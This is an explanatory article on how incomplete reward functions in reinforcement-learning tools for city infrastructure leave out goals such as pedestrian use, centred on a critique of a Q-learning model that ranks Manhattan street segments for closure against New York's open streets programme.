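# Incomplete objectives in reinforcement learning for city infrastructure: what happens to pedestrian use and other goals left out of the reward

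## How a reward function decides what a planning system pursues

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number for each result, and learns which actions bring the highest total. The formula that produces the number is the reward function. Researchers have used the method to lay out land and roads, route vehicles and time traffic lights. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Urban Decision Making* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 160 papers on these and related uses of machine learning in cities.

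People want to drive along a street without queuing, cross it safely and sit outside its cafés. A reward function usually covers a few of these goals, and anything the city cares about that has no term in the function is an omitted objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. *I Open at the Close* (Witter and Rosenblatt, 2023) provides a clear example from city planning. It describes a model trained to choose which Manhattan streets to close to cars, based on predicted traffic and collisions, and lists pedestrian use and tourist interest among the objectives not included.

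### A small town closes its streets

Suppose a town council wants some open streets, which are closed to most motor traffic so that people can walk, cycle or gather there. It is considering three road segments (stretches of street between two intersections): Mill Lane, Church Street and Station Road. It can close one a month. The council wants less congestion and fewer collisions, and it adds the two into a single trouble score.

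At the start of each month, the learning system receives the town's current state: which segments are closed, how many cars use the others, and what the weather is like. It then takes an action, which is to close one segment or none. The reward is how much the trouble score falls afterwards, so a closure that makes traffic worse gives a negative reward. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible.

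Taking the largest reward each month would be a poor policy. Closing Mill Lane lowers the trouble score by 4, but neither of the other streets can then close, because drivers need both as a detour. Closing Church Street lowers the score by only 3 but allows Station Road to close a month later, which lowers it by another 2. Reinforcement learning weighs early rewards against later ones using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one month away counts for γ times its size, a reward two months away for γ² times, and so on. With γ at 0.9, starting with Church Street is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, which is more than the 4 from Mill Lane. With γ at 0.3, it is worth only 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6, so closing Mill Lane is better.

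These sums are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the learned estimate of the long-run reward from taking it, on the assumption that the best available action follows at every later step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state that results; the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. (Where chance plays a part, the formula averages over the possible next states.)

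| First closure | Reward now | Best reward next month | Q-value, γ = 0.9 | Q-value, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Church Street | 3 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Station Road | 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The system learns these figures by trial and error in a simulation. It starts with arbitrary estimates, takes an action such as closing a street, and compares its old estimate for that action with the right-hand side of the equation, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. It then moves the estimate towards that figure and repeats the process many thousands of times. When a city has too many possible states to list in a table, a neural network produces the estimates.

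A fourth candidate, Dock Street, matches Church Street exactly in traffic, collisions and what can close afterwards. Each street is the other's detour, so only one of them can close. Two thousand people a day walk along Church Street and fifty along Dock Street. Both closures have a Q-value of 4.8, because the number of walkers does not affect it. Which street the trained system closes will therefore depend on chance, such as the random values the network started with. If Dock Street cut the trouble score by 3.01 instead of 3, the system would close Dock Street every time. Amodei and colleagues warn that a system may cause a major disruption in something unrewarded for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

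*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum of rewards over a complete run of states and actions to rank such runs. Two runs with the same sum rank equally, however else they differ. If the reward covers only traffic and collisions, a system given pedestrian counts as part of the state would use them only to help predict traffic and collisions. The reward function would need a separate term for pedestrian use before having more walkers on an open street could itself raise a plan's rank.

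### Designing a street and running it

Closing a street, placing a crosswalk and deciding which land goes to housing are design decisions, while timing traffic lights is an operating decision. Zheng and colleagues separate the two by how long the effects last, from years for land use and road layout to seconds for traffic lights. Reinforcement learning makes choices step by step, so it suits signal timing, where a controller chooses again every few seconds. It also suits design when a plan consists of many choices and each one changes the next, as closing Mill Lane did. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for using the method on land around transit stations, where the location and intensity of one development affect what makes sense beside it.

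A single project can use a separate reward for each kind of decision. *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to place crosswalks along a street and another to time the signals on the resulting layout. The placement reward depends on how long pedestrians take to reach a crosswalk and how many crosswalks the plan uses. Vehicle delay affects only the signal reward, which also includes pedestrian delay. A goal can therefore influence how a street is operated without influencing how it is designed. The order of the decisions matters because good signal timing can do little for pedestrians where the layout has no crossing.

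Researchers train both kinds of system in simulators. A learning system makes many bad choices before it makes good ones, and no city will let it practise by closing streets at random or holding ambulances at red lights. In *The Real Deal*, a review of reinforcement learning for traffic signals, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) add that the number of possible states and actions makes it impractical to write down in advance how traffic will respond to each signal change. A simulator computes the response instead. The most detailed simulators model each vehicle separately, with its own acceleration, braking and lane changes.

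Software computes the reward from the simulator's output, so the reward can include a goal only if the simulator models it or a measurement is available from outside the simulation. If the simulated town has no pedestrians, the software can't calculate pedestrian waiting time from the simulation. Chen and colleagues cite figures from an earlier survey of signal research that fit this pattern: 30% of the studies based the reward on queue lengths, 13% on vehicle delay and 9% on vehicle waiting time. They add that most simulations in the field assumed that all cars were the same size and had the same speed on an empty road.

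Including pedestrians in the calculation requires counting them first. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took its demand figures for eight signals from Wi-Fi logs and video analysis, and its trained policy handled up to 6,000 pedestrians and 558 vehicles an hour. A city without such records would have to collect them or guess how many people and vehicles use its signals.

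In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested how traffic-signal policies perform when some goals can be measured only once the system is running. They trained policies in one simulator and ran them in a second one that stood in for the real world. There they scored the policies on a hidden objective, which weighted the familiar goals differently and added carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, neither of which the training simulator could compute. On every road network and under every version of the hidden objective, the policies performed worse than one trained directly on it.

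The study also tested three repairs, each of which could use only the total score of a completed run. The one that worked estimated the hidden weights, which set how much each term of the reward counts relative to the others, and then retrained the policy. It kept the original policy as a fallback, so it could never end up worse than that policy. The other two generally left the controller performing worse than it did with no repair. Because the "real world" in the study was also a simulator, the size of the loss in an actual city remains unknown. The test covered only vehicles and left pedestrians for future work.

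### Four faults of a reward function

The true objective is everything the people concerned want from a decision. A reward that differs from it is a proxy reward. It can differ because a goal is missing, has too little weight, is measured badly, or is measured in only part of the city.

One signal controller has two of these faults at once. Most signal rewards count vehicles, but the reward in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) counts each delayed traveller in a car, bus or tram, so a full tram outweighs a lone driver. It leaves out pedestrians because it counts only people in vehicles, although the design is called "human-centric". The measure of delay is also weak. A traveller counts as delayed only while the vehicle is moving at less than 0.02 km/h, effectively at a standstill, so a bus creeping through a jam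 at 3 km/h adds nothing. The paper acknowledges that this figure is a proxy for delay.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) sets the threshold at 5 km/h, which counts the creeping bus. It also includes pedestrians, but only while they wait at designated crossing zones. It doesn't count someone who wants to cross halfway down the block, or the time someone spends walking a long way round to reach a signal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe similar partial coverage across a whole city. If monitoring speeds on every road costs too much, a city might monitor only the highways, and a system with that reward can improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

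A goal with too little weight is harder to spot than a missing one, because it still appears in the formula. Pan and colleagues consider a reward that combines commute time with a penalty for acceleration, meant to limit carbon emissions. If the penalty is too low, the system will increase emissions to shorten commutes slightly. Research on self-driving cars suggests that weights can be badly wrong. Collisions were among the most common outcomes included in the ten driving rewards Knox and colleagues examined closely. Yet of the nine rewards for which the comparison could be calculated, seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The researchers also judged, subjectively by their own account, that all ten left out at least one goal entirely.

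A goal with too little weight and a goal missing from the reward need different repairs. A council can raise a weight in an afternoon, once its members agree on the priority. To add walkers to the town's reward, it would first need a count of walkers on every street it might close and a way to predict how the count would change after a closure.

### Why an omitted objective may lose, gain or stay as it was

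Leaving a goal out of the reward does not by itself harm that goal. In the example town, the outcome for walkers depends on whether closing the streets they use would also improve the reward. If the busiest streets for walking have many collisions and little through traffic, a system that counts only traffic and collisions will close them, and walkers will benefit even though the reward has no term for them. If those streets are the main car routes, closing them raises the trouble score, so the system keeps them open to cars. If pedestrian use is unrelated to how closing a street affects the score, walkers do about as well as they would if the streets were chosen at random.

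The conflict is sharper at traffic signals. Green time at an intersection is limited, so each second given to cars on the main road makes anyone who wants to cross it wait a second longer. But a reward for short queues may well reduce emissions even if it doesn't include them, because cars that queue less also idle less.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because the present state of things often reflects what people want, and a disturbance moves things away from it. They also point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes. The first point seems weaker for pedestrians than for most things, since many streets are already laid out to suit drivers, and a disturbance there could just as easily help pedestrians.

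Experimental results are also mixed. Of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested, in traffic and other settings, five lowered the score on the true objective and four did not. In their traffic simulations, too low a penalty on lane changes lowered that score, but too low a penalty on acceleration did not. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves under what conditions endless optimisation of an incomplete reward must end badly, but whether a given street or intersection meets those conditions depends on the facts of that place. A reward function shows which goals its designers left out, but finding out what happened to those goals requires examining the plans and signal timings that training produced.

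## The New York Open Streets model: choosing streets by traffic and collisions

In 2009 New York City turned parts of Times Square and Herald Square into pedestrian plazas. Witter and Rosenblatt cite figures showing that travel times on routes along Broadway then fell by about 15%, and injuries to drivers and passengers on the avenue fell by 63%. *Streets for People* (2025), the New York City Comptroller's review of the city's open streets programme, reports that pedestrian injuries fell by 40% between 42nd and 47th Streets. Closing a street to cars can apparently help drivers as well as pedestrians, and Witter and Rosenblatt wanted to know closing which other Manhattan streets would have the same effect.

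Before-and-after figures are weak evidence of the effect of closing a street, because weather, events and traffic elsewhere change at the same time. The researchers therefore simulated closures on real past days. Their 2024 study uses traffic data from 2013 to 2015, before the city launched its programme in 2020. A model first predicts collisions, and a Q-learning system then uses those predictions to estimate the value of closing each road segment.

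### Predicting where collisions happen

New York doesn't count traffic on every street every day, so Witter and Rosenblatt inferred it from taxi records published by the city. The records gave the start and end point of each trip, 10 to 15 million a month, but not the route. Witter and Rosenblatt computed a shortest route for each trip and assumed that other vehicles drove where taxis did. Their data end in 2015 because the public records stopped including exact coordinates in 2016 over privacy concerns. The collision data came from police reports, and the weather data came from a single station in Central Park. A city map added about a hundred features of each street segment, such as its road type and traffic direction.

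The model predicts whether a collision occurred on a given road segment on a given day. Its training data covered 19,391 segments in Manhattan over three years, for a total of more than 21 million cases. Only 160,549 of them, or 0.76%, involved a collision.

The best model was a recurrent graph neural network. A graph neural network makes a prediction for each segment using the features of that segment and the segments connected to it. The recurrent part carries information forward from earlier days, so a run of bad weather can affect the forecast.

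Because collisions are so rare, a model that always predicted "no collision" would be right more than 99% of the time. In training, Witter and Rosenblatt therefore gave the collision cases as much total weight as all the other cases together. They compared models by macro-average recall, which is the mean of the share of collision cases and the share of collision-free cases that a model classifies correctly.

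| Model | Collision cases flagged | Collision-free cases left alone | Macro-average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical model | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| DSTGCN, an earlier network for predicting collisions | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Recurrent graph neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The best model averages 0.76 but raises about 39 false alarms for each collision it correctly flags. The test data contained 13,525 collision cases and about 1.79 million cases without a collision. At the rates in the table, the model flags about 10,000 of the collisions and raises about 394,000 false alarms.

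The reward in the second stage uses the model's probabilities, not its yes-or-no flags, so these false alarms do not enter it directly. The weighting used in training may be a bigger problem. A model trained this way gives a segment of average risk a score of about 0.5, although the true chance of a collision there on a given day is 0.76%. If that chance doubles to 1.52%, the score of a perfectly fitted model rises by about 0.17. If the chance doubles from 5% to 10% on a dangerous segment, the score rises by only about 0.06, although the increase in collisions is more than six times as large. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores before using them, the reward undervalues making the most dangerous streets safer.

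The yes-or-no question also leaves out how serious a collision was and who was hurt, so a scraped bumper counts the same as the death of someone crossing the road. Pedestrian safety therefore affects the reward only through the number of segments with any collision.

### The reward for closing a segment

In the second stage, each state is a historical day with some segments hypothetically closed. The system closes one more segment and moves to the next day, keeping all earlier closures. A complete run lasts a month.

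The reward depends on two totals. Collision risk, C, is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities over all segments. Traffic, D, is the density of cars per lane, also summed over all segments:

D = Σ (cars on the segment per day) / (number of lanes × length of the segment)

The two totals are in different units, so Witter and Rosenblatt divided each by its value on a randomly chosen day, C₀ or D₀. The sum of the results does the job of the trouble score in the example town:

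F = C / C₀ + D / D₀

reward = F before the closure − F after the closure

Suppose a closure reduces the traffic term, D / D₀, from 1.05 to 1.00 and increases the collision term, C / C₀, from 1.00 to 1.02. Their sum, F, falls from 2.05 to 2.02, so the system earns a reward of 0.03 for a plan that makes collisions more likely. A positive reward requires only that F fall, although Witter and Rosenblatt describe it as meaning that both collision risk and traffic have gone down. They weight the two terms equally and note that a city could change the weights to match its own priorities.

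Adding up a month of rewards gives a simple result. Write F₀ for the score on the first day, F₁ for the score on the next, and so on. Each day's score appears twice in the total, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and most of it cancels. With discount factor γ, what remains is

F₀ − (1 − γ)(F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + …)

The part after the minus sign is a weighted average of the later scores, with the nearest days counting most. In a run of fixed length, the last day gets the remaining weight. A segment's Q-value is an estimate of how far this weighted average will fall below today's score. Today's score is the same whichever segment the system closes, so the ranking of segments depends only on predicted collisions and car density on later days.

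Car density is a loose measure of congestion. Suppose a single-lane segment 100 metres long carries 500 cars a day, so it contributes 500 / 100 = 5 to D. Closing it sends the cars along three other segments, each two lanes wide and 200 metres long. Each of the three adds 500 / (2 × 200) = 1.25 to D, or 3.75 in all. D falls by 1.25 and the system earns a reward, although every driver now covers 600 metres instead of 100. The density term therefore rewards moving cars to long, wide streets, even when the journey takes longer.

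### Where the displaced cars go

When a segment closes, the simulator finds several of the shortest paths between the segment's two ends on the remaining streets and divides its cars among them. Witter and Rosenblatt call this local rerouting. It models a driver who sets out on the usual route, finds a street closed, goes around it and rejoins the route. They acknowledge that drivers who knew about the closure might take a different avenue from the start. But recomputing tens of millions of trips after each closure would have taken hours instead of seconds, and Q-learning requires simulating many closures.

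Local rerouting probably makes the streets next to a closure look busier than they really would be. Witter and Rosenblatt add in the extended version of the paper that the routes don't depend on traffic, so the simulator can send cars down a street that is already full.

The published description of the paths also appears to contain two errors. It gives the expected travel time on a segment as the speed limit multiplied by the length, when it should be the length divided by the speed. It then assigns cars to each path in proportion to the path's total time, which would send the most cars along the slowest path. If the code follows the text, simulated drivers avoid fast roads and prefer long detours, and both errors affect the Q-values.

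Researchers have since worked on faster ways to predict traffic after closures. *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes a neural network trained on 24,864 simulated traffic patterns from a road network in eastern Massachusetts, each with 5% to 30% of the roads removed. A neural network like this could replace the slow recomputation of routes. However, the Massachusetts road network has only 258 links, and Manhattan has 75 times as many segments.

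Two kinds of closure are invalid and can end a simulated month early. One is closing a segment when no other route connects its two ends, which can happen because the map stops at the edge of Manhattan. The other is closing a segment with no cars to reroute. Many real streets have cars but no inferred taxis, because the researchers gave each taxi trip a single shortest route and some segments lie on none of those routes.

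### The chosen streets against the city's own

The city's programme covered 121 segments in Manhattan. Witter and Rosenblatt compared them with the 121 segments that had the highest Q-values and with segments picked at random, using the simulated reward as the score. The segments with the highest Q-values consistently reduced the combined total of traffic and collision risk. The programme's segments varied widely and did worse on average than the random ones. (The paper's abstract puts this more mildly, describing the programme's streets as similar to randomly selected ones.)

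The simulated closures are stricter than the real ones. In the simulation, a closed segment stays closed to all cars until the month ends. According to the New York City Comptroller, the average open street in New York operated for about 33 hours a week in 2024, a fifth of the time. Some of the programme's streets also admit cars at very low speed, and others close only on school days, for children's arrival, recess or outdoor lessons. A street that causes jams when closed all month might cause none when closed only on Sunday afternoons. The programme's segments therefore got their low score under a stricter policy than the city's, and with traffic from before the programme existed.

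The larger problem is that the comparison scored the system's chosen segments on traffic and collisions, the same measures it had learned to choose them by. Even a perfect simulation would not fix this. Witter and Rosenblatt acknowledge that the strong result "makes sense" because training had optimised the Q-values for that measure. They add that the city chose its streets through applications and with a variety of concerns in mind.

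This kind of comparison gives no information about an omitted objective. The invented figures below describe two versions of Manhattan that differ only in where people walk.

| Segments closed | Average simulated score | Walkers per segment per day, version A | Walkers per segment per day, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-values | 0.5 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Random | −0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| City programme | −1.0 | 50 | 2,000 |

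In version A, the learned plan is better than the city's for both drivers and walkers. In version B, it loses nearly all the pedestrian use that the city's plan achieves. The researchers' chart would be the same in both cases, because walkers do not affect the score. To tell the two apart, someone would have to measure pedestrian use on each set of streets, as Al Rafi and colleagues did in their signal experiments when they scored controllers on goals absent from training.

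The programme's below-average traffic score may mean that city officials chose streets badly, or that they accepted some extra traffic in return for things that residents and businesses wanted. The application process makes the second explanation plausible. A block association, school, business or other local group proposes a street, and according to the New York City Comptroller, applicants need at least three letters of support and a plan for consulting the neighbourhood. The process does not direct applicants to the streets where a closure would most improve traffic.

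The system's measured advantage on the two goals in its reward may also be partly simulation error, because the same simulator trained the system and scored its choices. Any simulator scores some segments too high and others too low, and picking the top 121 of 19,391 tends to favour those scored too high. The random and programme segments get no such boost, because nobody chose them by their simulated scores.

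Witter and Rosenblatt sensibly recommend the model as an additional method for evaluating streets in the programme. An official could check a proposed street's Q-value for signs of traffic problems and still approve the street for other reasons. Leaving other goals out of the reward would do more damage if a city simply closed the 121 top-ranked streets.

### How the reward could affect walkers and cyclists

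No one has published pedestrian counts for the streets the model selects, so we can only infer how those choices would affect pedestrians. A few features of the model's design suggest where the effects would appear.

Under the rule about empty segments, the system cannot validly close a street to which the simulator assigns no cars. This rules out, for example, a narrow street full of restaurants where thousands of people walk but which no taxi has reason to use as a short cut. A city could close such a street with little disruption to drivers, so the model would exclude some of the easiest candidates for an open street, regardless of how many people walked there.

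The collision model adds another bias, which could distort the scoring of closures. Witter and Rosenblatt found that long, wide segments with high speed limits had higher predicted risk. More cars generally meant lower predicted risk, which they suggest is because slow traffic is easier to drive in. When a closure pushes cars onto a neighbouring street, the extra cars raise the density term but may lower the predicted number of collisions. The collision term does not protect people who have to cross that busier street, and the reward leaves out their longer wait at the kerb.

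Bike lanes slightly raised the predicted risk, which the researchers suggest may be because cycling in Manhattan is dangerous. Streets with bike lanes probably also have more cyclists, so more collisions can happen there even if the lanes make each ride safer. *Streetscape perception conditions the causal impacts of low-stress bicycle infrastructure* compared bikeshare trips in New York before and after the city installed new lanes, and found that trips on the affected routes rose by about 12%.

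The reward has no term for cycling, but bike lanes still affect it because the model associates them with more collisions. Closing a segment removes it and its predicted collisions from the simulated network, so a bike lane should make a segment slightly more attractive to close. Cyclists would then gain a car-free street. The effect is small, and a cyclist one block over could easily be worse off, because that street receives the diverted cars.

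Almost all the segments with the lowest Q-values run east to west. Witter and Rosenblatt attribute this to Manhattan's layout, which favours north-south travel with wide one-way avenues and synchronised signals. Their explanation is believable, and the pattern is some evidence that the model has picked up a real feature of the city. But many of the side streets where a block association might want to hold a street party also run east to west, including West 103rd Street, which the New York City Comptroller gives as an example of an open street run by its block association. The reward would tend to count against such streets because of their place in the traffic network, regardless of how residents used them.

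### Geographic spread and equity

Witter and Rosenblatt also argue that their method could make the programme's geographic distribution fairer. Critics had complained that affluent neighbourhoods benefited most, partly because streets enter the programme by application. On the researchers' maps, the programme's segments cluster in Downtown Manhattan and are absent from Midtown and most of the East Side. The segments with the highest Q-values are spread across more of the island.

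The New York City Comptroller found that 36 of Manhattan's 87 open streets in 2024 were clustered in Greenwich Village, SoHo, the Lower East Side and Chinatown. A plan that moved some of them elsewhere would bring an open street closer to people who now have none nearby.

Whether the wide spread of closures is fairer depends on whom it serves. The reward doesn't include income, race or distance to the nearest park, and the spread is a by-product of where closures happen to help traffic. Choosing 121 segments at random would also scatter them across Manhattan, but few people would call that equitable. Moving a closure from Chinatown to an office district in Midtown could make the distribution more even while leaving poorer residents with less space than before.

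New York defines need by more than geography. The New York City Comptroller explains that the transport department directs extra money to priority areas, which it selects by residents' race and income, the density of people and jobs, and how much it has already invested there. In 2024, Manhattan had 87 open streets and the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island had 80 combined, and a model that covers only Manhattan cannot narrow this gap between boroughs.

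Open streets vary in quality as well as location. For Transportation Alternatives' *Open Streets Forever*, members of the advocacy group visited every open street in the city at least once. They found large racial and economic inequities in the number and quality of the streets, and found that many listed streets were not operating. According to the New York City Comptroller's summary of a 2021 report by the group, the best-rated streets were near white, high-income neighbourhoods and were much more likely to be completely free of cars.

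This is partly because an open street needs someone to run it. Local groups put out the barriers, clean the street and raise much of the money, and the New York City Comptroller reports that well-funded business associations manage this better than volunteers do. In the simulator, closing a segment and keeping it closed takes no money or labour. If the system picked a street in a poor neighbourhood with no group able to look after it, the map would look fairer, but the street might never become an open street. As with pedestrian use, the model may help or harm equity, and we can't tell which from the Q-values.

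### Goals the researchers left for later

No later study appears to have extended the Manhattan model or retrained it with more goals. The closest recent work is Poudel and colleagues' crosswalk system, which does not choose streets to close.

Witter and Rosenblatt would like to use near-collisions as well as collisions, since near-collisions are more common and would give the model more data, but to their knowledge not even a fraction of Manhattan's street segments have the necessary cameras and sensors. They also acknowledge that neural networks are hard to interpret, which matters when the output is a decision about a public street, and that they have not tried the method in another city.

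More computing power would help with some of these limits, particularly rerouting, but not with goals left out of the reward, such as pedestrian use and tourist interest. The researchers suggest that future work could add terms for these goals to the reward function.

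## What New York's open streets are for, and what the model did not count

New York City's open streets programme began in spring 2020, when people needed room to meet outdoors at a distance during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Open Streets*, the web page on the programme from the city's transport department (NYC DOT), lists the programme's purposes as economic development, support for schools, walking and cycling, cultural events and community life. The list does not include less car traffic or fewer collisions, the two goals in Witter and Rosenblatt's reward.

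Other city documents do mention safety. NYC DOT finished rebuilding Avenue B, an open street in the East Village, in October 2026, and its *Mamdani Administration Delivers Permanent Upgrades to Manhattan’s Avenue B Open Street* (2026) gives pedestrian and cyclist safety as a main aim. The new layout also cuts car traffic on Avenue B to make it better for walking and cycling. The model's traffic term covers all of Manhattan, so a closure can meet the city's aim on one street and still earn a negative reward.

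### What people use the streets for

Closures on shopping streets are usually meant to bring in customers. Business groups put on events, and from 2027 restaurants on some open streets will be able to reserve part of the roadway for their own tables. A closure on a residential block may serve its purpose just by keeping cars out. The New York City Comptroller describes a Hasidic neighbourhood on Staten Island where the nearest park is too far to walk to and children had nowhere to play outdoors except a busy street.

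The city intends school streets especially for schools with no gym or playground. One Brooklyn school teaches cycling on its open street and told the comptroller's office that the share of second graders who can ride a bike rose from 35% to over 90%.

Fifth Avenue illustrates tourist interest, one of the goals that Witter and Rosenblatt left out. Its holiday closures have drawn huge crowds, but the city planned to close it for only six hours on one Sunday in December 2026 (Duggan, 2026, *Fifth Avenue’s Holiday Open Street Will Return for Only Six Hours*). The avenue is also a major traffic route, so a closure that pleases visitors could easily make traffic worse.

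### How a street gets into the programme

The city chooses among the local groups that apply based on "partner capacity", meaning their ability to run the street, and "equity goals", according to Gonella (2026) in *NYC looks to grow involvement in Open Streets*. According to NYC DOT's *2024 Open Streets Annual Report*, that year's partners included 72 schools, 82 community organisations, 19 restaurant groups and 15 business improvement districts, which are associations funded by a charge on local property. Most of these groups have an interest in one particular block. The model compares all of Manhattan's 19,391 road segments, which nobody in the city's process does.

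The programme peaked at 326 streets in 2021, fell to 202 in 2023 and rose to 232 in 2024. The 232 streets covered about 45 miles, less than 1% of the city's 6,300 miles of street. The department's page has 193 listings for 2026, a few of them for the same block at different times of year. Manhattan has 69 of the listings, and none is for a round-the-clock closure, whereas a closure in the model lasts all 168 hours of the week. East 77th Street, for example, closes for six hours a week, during recess at a private school, and Gansevoort Street closes for 70.

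*Mamdani wants to change NYC's streets* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the city's new five-year plan aims to ban cars outside 250 schools but gives few details about where. Only 48 of the city's 1,619 public schools took part in School Streets in 2025–26 (Streetsblog NYC, *City Comptroller Urges Mamdani to Cut 'School Streets' Red Tape*, 2026), so many more streets will have to be chosen.

Critics object that choosing streets by application favours groups with money and staff. Operators pay their costs first and claim back up to $20,000, and some told the comptroller's office they had waited two years for the money. Events can also require up to $1 million in liability insurance. In 2021, the advocacy group Transportation Alternatives found 24 miles of working open streets. Eight of those miles were in Manhattan and half a mile was in the Bronx, according to The City's *De Blasio’s ‘Open Streets’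 Stalled at Fraction of Promised Hundred Miles* (2021).

The City Council has since required a fair distribution, and the department pays for staff and maintenance at some sites in poorer areas. In 2024, 64% of open streets were in the top two tiers of the department's priority areas. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the city's streets those areas contain.

Neither the application process nor the model selects streets by need, and school streets show this most clearly. Of the 21 school listings in Manhattan for 2026, 13 are for private schools, including Dalton and Buckley, while nearly a quarter of public school students attend a school with no outdoor educational space. In August 2026, the NYC Comptroller recommended that the city prioritize school buildings without an area for physical education.

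### What the city and researchers have measured

The data on pedestrian use are among the weakest. The department's 2024 report gives the number of blocks, partners and events, but not the number of people walking or cycling. One neighbourhood group in Manhattan tracked use of its street and compared it with a weekend before the pandemic. In 2025, the New York City Comptroller recommended that the city regularly measure use of open streets and publish the results.

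The figures on injuries come mostly from advocates of car-free streets. The news site Streetsblog found that crashes on 34th Avenue in Queens fell by 77% and injuries by 89% after two seasons as an open street. Transportation Alternatives found that cyclist injuries fell by 17% on open streets while rising across the city. Both comparisons include the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal. A street with fewer cars should have fewer crashes, but both comparisons leave out the streets that took the diverted cars, so they don't show whether the total fell. The model handles this better because its reward covers predicted collisions on every street segment in Manhattan.

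The best-known business figures come from a study the transport department published in 2022. Sales at restaurants and bars on five open streets were 19% above their pre-pandemic level, while sales at restaurants and bars nearby were 29% below. The pandemic period ran from March 2020 to August 2021, according to Streetsblog NYC (2022). For much of that time the authorities banned or limited indoor dining, which gave restaurants with a whole street for their tables an advantage they would not normally have, so the comparison is a poor guide to what an open street does for business today.

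Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*. They studied three streets that closed at least four days a week in 2021, two in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. They compared visitor numbers at the businesses on each street with those of a weighted mix of other businesses that had followed the same trend before the closure. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the closure.

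The answer depended on which businesses they used for comparison. With businesses 500 to 800 metres away, they found no significant change in visits on any of the three streets. With businesses that shared few customers with the open street, they found these increases:

| Open street | All visits | Visits to food businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown Brooklyn Partnership | 24% | 25% |
| Washington Irving High School | 27% | 32% |
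| Community League of the Heights | 33% | 42% |

The researchers argue that nearby businesses also gain from the open street's visitors, so using them as the comparison hides the effect. In simulated data with a known effect, the comparison based on shared customers estimated it correctly and the one based on distance did not. Their argument is convincing, but businesses with different customers may have recovered from the pandemic at a different pace. The street by Washington Irving High School was closed to traffic from September to December 2021, just as students were returning to classrooms, so some of the increase there may have had nothing to do with the closure.

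The state comptroller's report of January 2026 covers more streets but has a weaker design. More than 74% of the non-school sites that operated for over a year gained retail and restaurant jobs between their first year and their latest. Many sites first operated in 2020 or 2021, when restaurants had laid off much of their staff. Of the sites that gained jobs, only about 27% had more jobs than before the pandemic, according to BK Reader's *Open Streets Program Boosted Brooklyn Jobs, But Challenges Remain*. Open streets in Queens and on Staten Island did worse than the rest of their boroughs.

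The same report examined complaints to the city's 311 line. Between 2020 and 2024, residential noise complaints fell by 20% on open streets and by 8.4% elsewhere, while illegal parking complaints on open streets rose by 178%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Open Streets are Business Incubators, Yet Another Report Shows*. Illegal parking is the most common complaint across the city too, and without the citywide increase it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is due to the programme. 2020 is again an odd starting point, because people were at home far more than usual.

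### The city's purposes and the model's reward

The table compares the programme's purposes with the reward. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested these conflicts in Manhattan.

| Purpose | In the reward? | Data for every street? | Could it conflict with less traffic or fewer collisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No | No | Yes, where busy walking streets are also main car routes |
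| Cycling | No | No, though bikeshare records cover some trips | Yes, if diverted cars use the next cycling route |
| School play and arrivals | No | Partly: school locations are known | Sometimes, but many closures are short |
| Dining and shopping | No | Partly: tax filings and phone-based visit counts | Yes, on shopping avenues |
| Events and neighbourhood life | No | No | Usually little, if the closure lasts a few hours |
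| Tourist interest | No | No | Yes, on major avenues |
| Safety | Partly, through predicted collisions | Yes, from police reports | A gain in traffic can outweigh a loss in safety |
| Fair access | No | Partly: the city's priority areas | Depends on where closures would help traffic |

School play would probably be the easiest goal to add, because the city knows where its schools are and has some data on their outdoor space. Community life would be the hardest. Nearly all the operators interviewed for the New York City Comptroller's study named it among the main benefits, but they had chosen to run an open street, and their answers don't measure community life on streets that have never closed.

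The model works in whole days, so even if its reward included a term for school play, a closure at recess would score the same as one at midnight.

### Why the city's streets scored no better than random ones

The programme's streets may have scored no better than random ones because the city chose them poorly, or because it chose them for goals the score leaves out.

One reason to think the streets were poorly chosen is the application process, which can favour an ordinary street with a well-organised business group over an ideal street that has no one to run it. If applicants' ability to run a street mostly decides the outcome, the programme's streets might be no better than random ones for walkers or children either. Many have also been short-lived. Of the 510 sites that operated at some point between 2020 and 2024, only 62 did so every year, although the comptroller's study attributes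 much of the decline to weak funding and support.

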